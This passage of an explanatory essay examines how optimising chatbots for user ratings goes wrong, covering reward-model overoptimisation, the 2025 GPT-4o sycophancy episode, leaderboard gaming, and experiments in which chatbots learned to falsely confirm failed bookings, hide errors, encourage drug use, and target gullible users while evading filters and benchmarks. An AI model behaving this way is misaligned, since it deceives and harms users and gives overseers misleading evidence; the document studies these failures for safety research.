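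The theorem is less worrying for chatbots than it may sound. Developers normally stop well before the proxy reaches its maximum, and some good qualities don't compete for resources, since a reply can be both accurate and polite. Ratings also reflect some qualities that no developer specified, because users mark a chatbot down for rudeness or obvious mistakes. Qualities that users can't see, such as whether a business plan is sound, are closest to omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, in their model, a person can gain by updating the proxy as the system works.

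### Over-optimised preference models

Engineers ran into this problem when they began training chatbots against preference models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large preference model in place of human raters and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They trained smaller preference models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one. They then optimised a chatbot against each smaller model and tracked both that model's score and the gold score.

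The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point by d = √KL, where KL is the divergence in the training formula given earlier. Two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly the errors build up. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak when picking from about 150 answers and disappear at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on data up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions with as many as 60,000.

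Larger preference models and more data raised the peak gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the preference models hardly did better than chance. The KL penalty in the training formula kept the chatbot closer to its starting point but did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

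They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors would have slowed the gains without reversing them. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because models in 2022 were too weak to manipulate their raters. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could do so.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate preference model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

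Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, answers' true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A chatbot that has moved a divergence of K from its starting point, using M comparisons, can gain at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, moving further can improve the chatbot. Once the logarithm is smaller, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further movement risks over-optimisation. The best K therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 38%.

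In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter preference model, this pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Aouad and colleagues conclude that training on preferences closely resembles using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random draws. This is much the same calculation as for the best of 100 videos.

In all these studies that use a gold score, the score measures what a rater prefers, so a fall in it means only that the chatbot has become worse at pleasing raters. Gao and colleagues note that raters' labels can also differ from what people really want, and that their experiments don't capture this. If raters prefer praise for an unsound business plan, that praise gets a higher gold score. A chatbot could therefore reach the top of the curve, with no over-optimisation in this sense, and still praise the plan.

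### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot optimised too far towards pleasing its users is a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published two accounts of it. Later that year, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

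OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Four employees said a version known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

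OpenAI's own tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users who tried it had liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

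The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but in that case OpenAI's wording makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

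OpenAI could report directly what it had trained, tested and launched, but it was more cautious about why the model became sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

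Changes that look harmless individually could combine in this way. Suppose the main reward scores criticism of an unsound plan 1 point higher than praise, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 in favour of praise. Criticism still scores 0.6 higher after one change and 0.2 higher after two. With all three, praise scores 0.2 higher, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

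Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found the cause: training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. That fits OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. But neither of OpenAI's accounts describes the most direct test, retraining the same model without the thumbs reward. The reward is therefore a likely cause, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from it.

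The problem continued after OpenAI restored the earlier version, known as GG, which dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, but the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August it released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

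Fortune (2026) reported that users still attached to GPT-4o were protesting OpenAI's plan to retire it on February 13, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold by comparison. OpenAI said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day.

### How an A/B test optimises

A company that A/B tests finished versions of a model and launches whichever scores highest is optimising that score as well as checking the model. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. If some versions happen to flatter users more, and flattery brings people back, the company will tend to launch those versions, even if nobody intended the model to flatter.

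One round of selection has little effect. The best of five candidates is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the typical one on the chosen measure. If return rates had a correlation of −0.2 with benefit among the candidates, picking the winner would reduce users' benefit by about 0.23 standard deviations. But each winner becomes the starting point for the next update, so after ten rounds the loss would be about 2.3 standard deviations if new candidates varied as much each time. With a correlation of +0.2, users would gain the same amount, so companies need to know the sign of the correlation before they rely on these tests.

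OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among the results it looks at in A/B tests, and it had just added thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts them, so good results in the GPT-4o test were weak evidence about whether the training had gone wrong. The expert testers were a more independent check because their judgement had played no part in the reward.

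The test also averaged over users, so a version could win because most people mildly preferred it, even though a minority strongly disliked it. This may be why the winning version did well in the test and then drew so many complaints.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let volunteers try some updates early and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B results are good. These changes are sensible, but a sycophancy test itself becomes a proxy if developers keep adjusting candidate models until one passes, because a model can stop flattering people in the ways the test covers and keep flattering them in others.

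### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

Public leaderboards give competing companies the same incentive. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and ranks chatbots by which answers visitors vote for. When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it entered an experimental version on the leaderboard that was different from the one people could download.

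After questions from users, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) noted that this model's answers in the published contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version later ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. Meta replied that it often experimented with different versions and had optimised the customised one for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the model experimental.

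Voters who preferred the longer, livelier of two answers were presumably reporting their judged satisfaction accurately. The dispute arose because readers of the leaderboard used the ranking to judge a different model from the one voters had rated, and often to judge qualities that a voter can't assess from a quick reading.

Companies could also raise their scores through regressional Goodhart alone, by testing many variants and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that choosing the best score in this way biases the rankings. If 27 variants are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the highest will be about two standard errors above their true score. The same study estimated that training on even limited extra data from the Arena could raise performance by up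 to 112% on a test built from similar questions, which gives companies a strong incentive to learn what Arena users ask and like.

### Which parts of training cause sycophancy

The GPT-4o episode suggests a simple explanation of sycophancy: users reward agreement, and training amplifies it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether users reward agreement. They graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons, counting agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for a challenge.

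People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset Anthropic collected, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's factual claim was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple story.

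When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned against it by 2.3 points. The preference for agreement seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

A weak preference can also have a strong effect after training. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. If answers differed in nothing else, a preference model trained on the comparisons that weren't ties would learn a reward gap of about 0.35. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, a chatbot that had given the more agreeable answer half the time would then give it 97% of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the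 comparisons.

Researchers trained a small Llama model using AI judges. A language model wrote the judges' grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without any mention of sycophancy, but some of the instructions rewarded it anyway. The instructions for social harmony, for example, were to favour avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps.

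The effect was modest, and the researchers chose those 20 values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer who replaces users' ratings with a reasonable-sounding description of good service could still reward flattery by accident.

Information about the user had a larger effect than the rubrics. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although the profiles described invented people.

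Models can also learn sycophancy from training data that contains no flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OLMo 3, a model with public training data, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, although the researchers found no example of this behaviour in the data.

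The cause seems to be the source of the answers. In much of the data, a large model had written the preferred answers and a small one the rejected answers, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to pressure. Training apparently taught OLMo to resemble the large model in this respect too. When Blank and colleagues trained it on only those pairs, the rate was 35%, but it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Filtering out as many as 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

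A developer therefore can't prevent sycophancy just by deleting flattering answers from the data, or assume that it comes from users' taste for flattery. Blank and colleagues studied giving in to pressure on factual questions, so their result may not explain the praise for soggy cereal. But it is another reason to be cautious about blaming users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for everything that went wrong with GPT-4o.

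### When moderate optimisation still helps

Satisfaction scores are still useful to developers. In the imaginary chatbot, the four-attribute recommender and Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising an imperfect proxy improved results at first, though further optimisation made them worse. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are also useful, since OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

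Moderate optimisation is most likely to help when, among the answers a system ordinarily gives, those that score higher already benefit users more. It should also keep the system close to its ordinary answers, because "typical" outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, according to *Embedded Agency*. Higher scores often go with greater benefit in coding help, but not when the system praises an unsound business plan. In that case, stopping optimisation early only limits the damage.

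Developers can optimise further if they collect new ratings during training, because these ratings cover the unusual answers that the model has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into k rounds, with new comparisons for each, raises the final gold score by β·d·log k. This estimate assumes that every round behaves like the first. The extra ratings also don't correct mistakes that raters make consistently.

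The hardest part of optimising a satisfaction score is knowing when to stop, because the score keeps rising after the benefit to users has begun to fall. Developers need a second measure that they don't train on, such as careful expert reviews of a few hundred answers at each stage. Experts could check whether the business plans that the chatbot praised were sound, and the developer could stop training when the share of sound plans began to drop. These reviews are too slow and expensive to supply millions of rewards, but they only need to show whether the benefit is rising or falling.

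## How a system can manipulate the satisfaction users report

A satisfaction score can rise because a system serves its users better or because it influences what they report. The second is called feedback gaming. Some of it is open, as when an app presses users for a five-star rating. Manipulation is harder to deal with because users can't correct for an influence they don't notice.

### What counts as manipulation

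Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the existing definitions by four features:

- **Incentive.** Influencing people in this way raises the reward that the system gets in training.
- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning for the effect, so the influence forms a pattern and isn't a fluke.
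- **Covertness.** The person doesn't know that the system is trying to change what she thinks, feels or does, or doesn't know how.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

Manipulation differs from persuasion, coercion and error mainly in being covert. Suppose the woman with the unsound business plan is leaning towards giving it up. If a chatbot shows her sales figures from similar shops and she changes her mind, it has persuaded her, because she can see what it is doing and accepts it. If it refuses to return her files until she gives it five stars, it has coerced her, because she can see what it is doing but doesn't accept it. If it misreads a number and calls the plan sound, it has made an error, provided it was just as likely to make a mistake that led to an unwelcome answer.

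Deception, which Carroll and colleagues treat as one kind of manipulation, means deliberately causing a false belief. It doesn't require a false statement. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about real crashes that happened recently. The chatbot could likewise list five true strengths of the business plan and leave out the rent.

Flattery is a borderline case of manipulation. A user who knows that a chatbot praises everyone can discount its praise. But the influence is covert if she mistakes the praise for an assessment when the chatbot gives it because praise has earned high ratings.

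Covertness is still an imperfect test for manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts it as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. People may also be wrong about what influenced them, so asking them whether they noticed is not conclusive.

Harm is even harder to include in a definition, because someone has to decide how the user would have fared without the system and which changes in her are bad. Some covert influences seem to do good, such as a default setting on a form that leads more people to register as organ donors. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) leaves harm out and defines an AI system as manipulative when it covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her. Treating the amount of harm as a separate question seems better here too. A system manipulates a user when it regularly influences her in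 ways she doesn't notice, and does so because such influence has raised its reward.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

The word "regularly" in that definition partly replaces the requirement of intent found in others. Carroll and colleagues point out that systems try things at random during training, so a definition that ignored intent altogether could count a single misleading reply as manipulation when it looks more like an accident. Requiring intent is also awkward, because nobody agrees on how to detect it in a machine. One proposal counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them by the system's own goals and model of the world. Applying that test requires access to the system's goals and world model, which a language model doesn't store in readable form.

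In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that a language model cannot be a sycophant, because a sycophant flatters someone to gain an advantage and a model has no interests. They prefer to call models complacent, by which they mean a "structural tendency to agree with user input" that comes from training data, rewards and design. They add that calling models sycophantic encourages people to blame the model, when the developers chose the rewards. Complacency can also be measured, for example by how often a model accepts a false premise without comment.

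They are right that a chatbot's training doesn't require it to have motives. But "complacent" describes only a system that goes along with what users say. It doesn't fit a chatbot that tells a user her table is booked after the booking has failed, since she never claimed that it was booked. It fits even less well when a chatbot encourages drug use only among users whose profiles describe them as easily led. Williams and colleagues produced both behaviours in experiments described later in this section. We can call these behaviours manipulation without a theory of machine motives and without excusing the developers. Carroll and colleagues use the word "intent" and still insist that designers remain responsible.

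### Why ratings reward influence

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a restaurant and the booking fails. If the chatbot admits this, she gives it two stars. If it tells her that the table is hers, she gives it five, unless she finds out before she rates it, in which case she gives it one. If she finds out in time with probability c, the false confirmation earns an average of

5(1 − c) + 1·c = 5 − 4c

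which is more than two stars whenever c is below 0.75. Most people rate a chat when it ends and discover the missing table when they arrive at the restaurant, so c is close to zero. A rating collected the morning after the dinner would reverse the incentive.

A system can learn to deceive users without being instructed to, because training rewards a rating equally whether the system earned it with a booking or with a false confirmation. Carroll and colleagues describe a general way to look for such incentives. An engineer diagrams what affects what, then checks whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's beliefs or moods, as one always does when the system is trained on ratings.

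Earning a reward by changing what users believe isn't bad in itself. A tutor that chooses the order of maths exercises does this too, and it would be useless otherwise. The danger is that a system can raise its rating without helping, and the incentive to do so is strongest when helping is difficult or impossible. The chatbot, for example, can't earn five stars by booking the table because the restaurant's system is down.

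### Failures that users can't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of what a system does. This partial view is now common, as when a chatbot reads web pages, runs programs and calls booking services but shows its user only a summary.

In their model, a sequence of events s has a true value G(s) to the user. She doesn't see s itself but an observation O(s), such as a log file. From this she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to every sequence s′ that could have produced what she saw. Her ratings therefore reflect

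G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s))·G(s′)

which is how good the events look to her. Standard training on human feedback assumes that she saw everything, so it maximises G_obs in place of G.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, an untouched computer 0, and a failed installation −5 if she sees the error and −6 if she doesn't, because she won't know what to repair. Half of all attempts succeed. An assistant that leaves errors visible is worth 0.5 on average and one that hides them is worth 0. When the log is blank, however, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks a hidden failure has probability p, hiding errors appears to be worth

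½·6 + ½·(−6p) = 3 − 3p

Hiding errors looks better to the user than showing them unless p is above 5/6. A fairly trusting user, with p at 0.1, would value the worse assistant, which hides errors, at 2.7 and the better one, which shows them, at 0.5.

Making users more suspicious creates a different problem. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation produces no message, and a suspicious user assumes the assistant skipped the job. Training then favours an assistant that prints a long log she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

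They proved that, when observations depend only on what happened and involve no chance, training of this kind can go wrong only in these two ways. Let J be a system's true average value and J_obs its apparent average value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which users overestimate it, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

If a system that training prefers differs in both scores from one that is really best, it has a higher observed score (J_obs) and a lower true score (J). Users' overestimation minus their underestimation (E⁺ − E⁻) must therefore be larger for the system that training prefers. Either users overestimate it more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less at the expense of a worse result, which the paper calls overjustification. Both can happen together.

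The theorem assumes that users don't know how the assistant usually behaves. If a user knew exactly how often it hid its failures, and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average. In practice, people slowly learn to distrust an assistant that has let them down, but a developer may update it before they catch up.

Developers could try to correct for what users can't see by including users' beliefs in the training formula. In four toy cases where standard training chose the wrong action, this correction found the right one three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction also requires knowing what users believe, and sometimes no amount of feedback is enough, because a user who never sees the difference between two outcomes can't show through her ratings which one she prefers. Developers could also have some raters inspect everything,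 which costs more, or let users question the system about what it did, which helps only if it answers truthfully.

### Persuading people who could have checked

A system can also exploit people who can see everything but may not have time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators and two 7-billion-parameter models, which were small even then. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. After training each model to win approval, the researchers asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the models' work was correct. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more when they were right.

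The models became hardly any more accurate, but evaluators approved of their work more often.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of careful human judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
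| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the top row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When the trained reading model defended a wrong answer, it invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests that evaluators typically tried. In one example, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

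When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than training in general. The programming result is less natural than the others, because the researchers lacked enough human ratings and instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward to imitate evaluators, and its correlation with evaluators' judgments (0.59) was close to the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63). The readers also had only three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, though most people spend less time than that before they click a thumbs-up.

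### Choosing whom and when to ask

A system can also raise its score without changing anyone's opinion if it has some control over who gives a rating and when. An app that asks for a star rating only after a user types "thanks" will get ratings mostly from satisfied users. The same happens when a chatbot's warm goodbye prompts more satisfied users to rate it. The average rating then misleads anyone who reads it, even though no user has been misled.

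A chatbot usually can't decide when the rating form appears, but it can influence what happens before then. It can delay bad news by asking for more details, or steer the conversation towards something pleasant before the user leaves. A developer who automatically tuned the form's timing to get the highest average rating would be training the system to choose when the form appears as well.

### Machines trained to produce smiles

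The extreme version of this worry predates chatbots. In a 2001 magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very intelligent machines safe. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that the more powerful machines were "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy".

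Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, quotes the proposal in his essay *Magical Categories* as one that somebody seriously made. He had attacked it on a mailing list in May 2003, in a message that Hibbard quoted and answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The machine values whatever its recogniser classifies as human happiness.
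2. Things other than happy lives can set off the recogniser, such as people on a euphoria drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".
3. A machine powerful enough to make such things could get a far higher score from them than from making people happy.
4. So it would make them, and real people would only be in the way.

Yudkowsky added that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people, or as long as it calculated that it would lose a fight. Tests on a weaker machine would therefore not show that a more powerful one was safe.

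Hibbard replied that the scenario combines great intelligence with an absurd failure of intelligence. He argued that a machine capable of all this would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that pictures of smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework for training by reward, with one kind of neural network.

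Yudkowsky answered that a machine could distinguish a mannequin from a person and still value the mannequin, because its training examples never settled whether unusual cases count. He seems right. Intelligence can enable a machine to work out what its designers meant, but whether it acts on that depends on what it is rewarded for. A machine that could tell smiles and happiness apart would still produce smiles if smiles were what it valued.

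Hibbard gave a better defence in another version of the proposal, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, where he wrote that happy humans should reinforce the machines' behaviour. This rules out mannequins if the machine can tell who is human, but it doesn't rule out the drug, since drugged people may really feel happy. Anyone who thinks satisfaction is only a feeling has little reason to object to that outcome, or to the experience machine. The machine must also detect happiness by some outward sign, and it could learn to produce any sign it uses.

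The argument concerns a machine far more powerful than any chatbot, and it does not show that anyone will build one. But a thumbs-up, like the smile in Hibbard's proposal, is a sign of satisfaction, and researchers can test whether training a much weaker system on thumbs-ups leads it to get them without satisfying users.

### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran such a test. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of their settings. The training loop had four steps:

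1. The chatbot talks with thousands of simulated users, whose parts another language model plays.
2. A language model takes each user's point of view and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An update makes replies like the former more likely and replies like the latter less likely, and the loop starts again with the new chatbot.

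The researchers continued until ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

In therapy conversations, users described a problem, such as addiction or violent anger, and wanted permission to give in to it. The chatbot learned to give permission. It told a chef with a past overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea, and it advised a pharmacist with a gambling habit on how to steal medicine unnoticed.

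**Booking.** Users asked for a table, hotel, flight or ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, even when the error message included an instruction not to give false information. Sometimes it left out the error and asked for more details, or suggested the trip might not be worth making.

In the simulation, users asked a chatbot for advice when they were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip the medicine that kept his body from rejecting the organ.

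**Politics.** Users asked leading questions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view they implied, including support for political violence.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. They also spread to situations the models hadn't been trained on. Users whose bookings had failed gave the original model an average rating of 2.9 out of 10, and gave a model trained on bookings 8.3. A model trained only to give advice got 7.7 from them, because it too had begun to confirm bookings that didn't exist.

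### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Not all users would probably reward a therapist for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. Susceptible users, whom they call "gameable", gave high ratings for encouragement, while the others gave high ratings for sound advice. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the therapist and the others as independent.

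Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers showed this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. Both had the same history and sent the same message. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to look for its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his family was weak and that he should shout more.

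The paper's ratings show why the chatbot needed to tell users apart. Training a version only on susceptible users raised their ratings from 4.3 to 8.6 but lowered independent users' ratings from 6.8 to 1.4. Encouragement therefore gained about 4.3 points with a susceptible user and lost about 5.4 with an independent one. A chatbot that couldn't distinguish between them would gain from encouraging a user only if that user was more than about 55% likely to be susceptible. If 2% of users were susceptible, encouraging everyone would lower its average rating by about 5 points.

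A modest clue can be enough to cross that threshold. Suppose 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others use a certain phrase in their messages. Someone who uses it then has about a 65% chance of being susceptible, so encouragement leads to higher reported satisfaction on average than sound advice. If 5% of the others use it, the chance falls to 27%, and sound advice leads to higher reported satisfaction. More information about users, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations, therefore makes targeting more effective at raising reported satisfaction.

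A chatbot can identify susceptible users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to encourage those who liked red. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it guessed from the user's next reply. It then behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others, so its wrong guesses also harmed people who would never have rated the harmful behaviour highly.

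The average rating would not have alerted a developer to the manipulation. Training with 2% susceptible users raised ratings from 4.3 to 6.5 among those users and from 6.8 to 7.1 among other users. These other users, whom the chatbot treated well, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the rise in the overall average.

### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious precautions. They mixed examples of harmless behaviour into the training data, but this had little effect even when such examples made up 75% of it. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. Filtering reduced harm in some settings, but no version they tried was reliable.

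In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the chatbot learned from the borderline cases that remained. If slightly indulgent replies consistently get higher ratings than neutral ones, training can make the chatbot more indulgent than any reply in its data, even if every harmful example has been removed.

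In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed the harm. It stopped the chatbot from inventing bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. The chatbot warned one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring, and never mentioned the error. The filtering model had access to the error, and its instructions specifically described hiding errors as deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the work, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole. As long as ratings reward manipulation, removing one form leaves room for another that is harder to detect.

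Standard tests barely detected the change. The researchers ran the trained models on two published sycophancy tests, one about quiz answers and one about feedback on users' work, and on a toxic language test. A higher score on these tests means worse behaviour.

| Model | Sycophancy, answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
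| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model with added safety data scored best on two of the three tests and second-best on the other, although it was still harmful in therapy conversations. It had learned to do well on the kind of questions that tests contain. The model that targeted 2% of users scored much like the original, presumably because the test questions didn't include the profiles that triggered the harmful behaviour. One of the researchers, replying to a reader, guessed that scores would be much worse if every question included such a profile. Developers could run similar tests using the stored memories of real users, but they would need to know which behaviour to look for.

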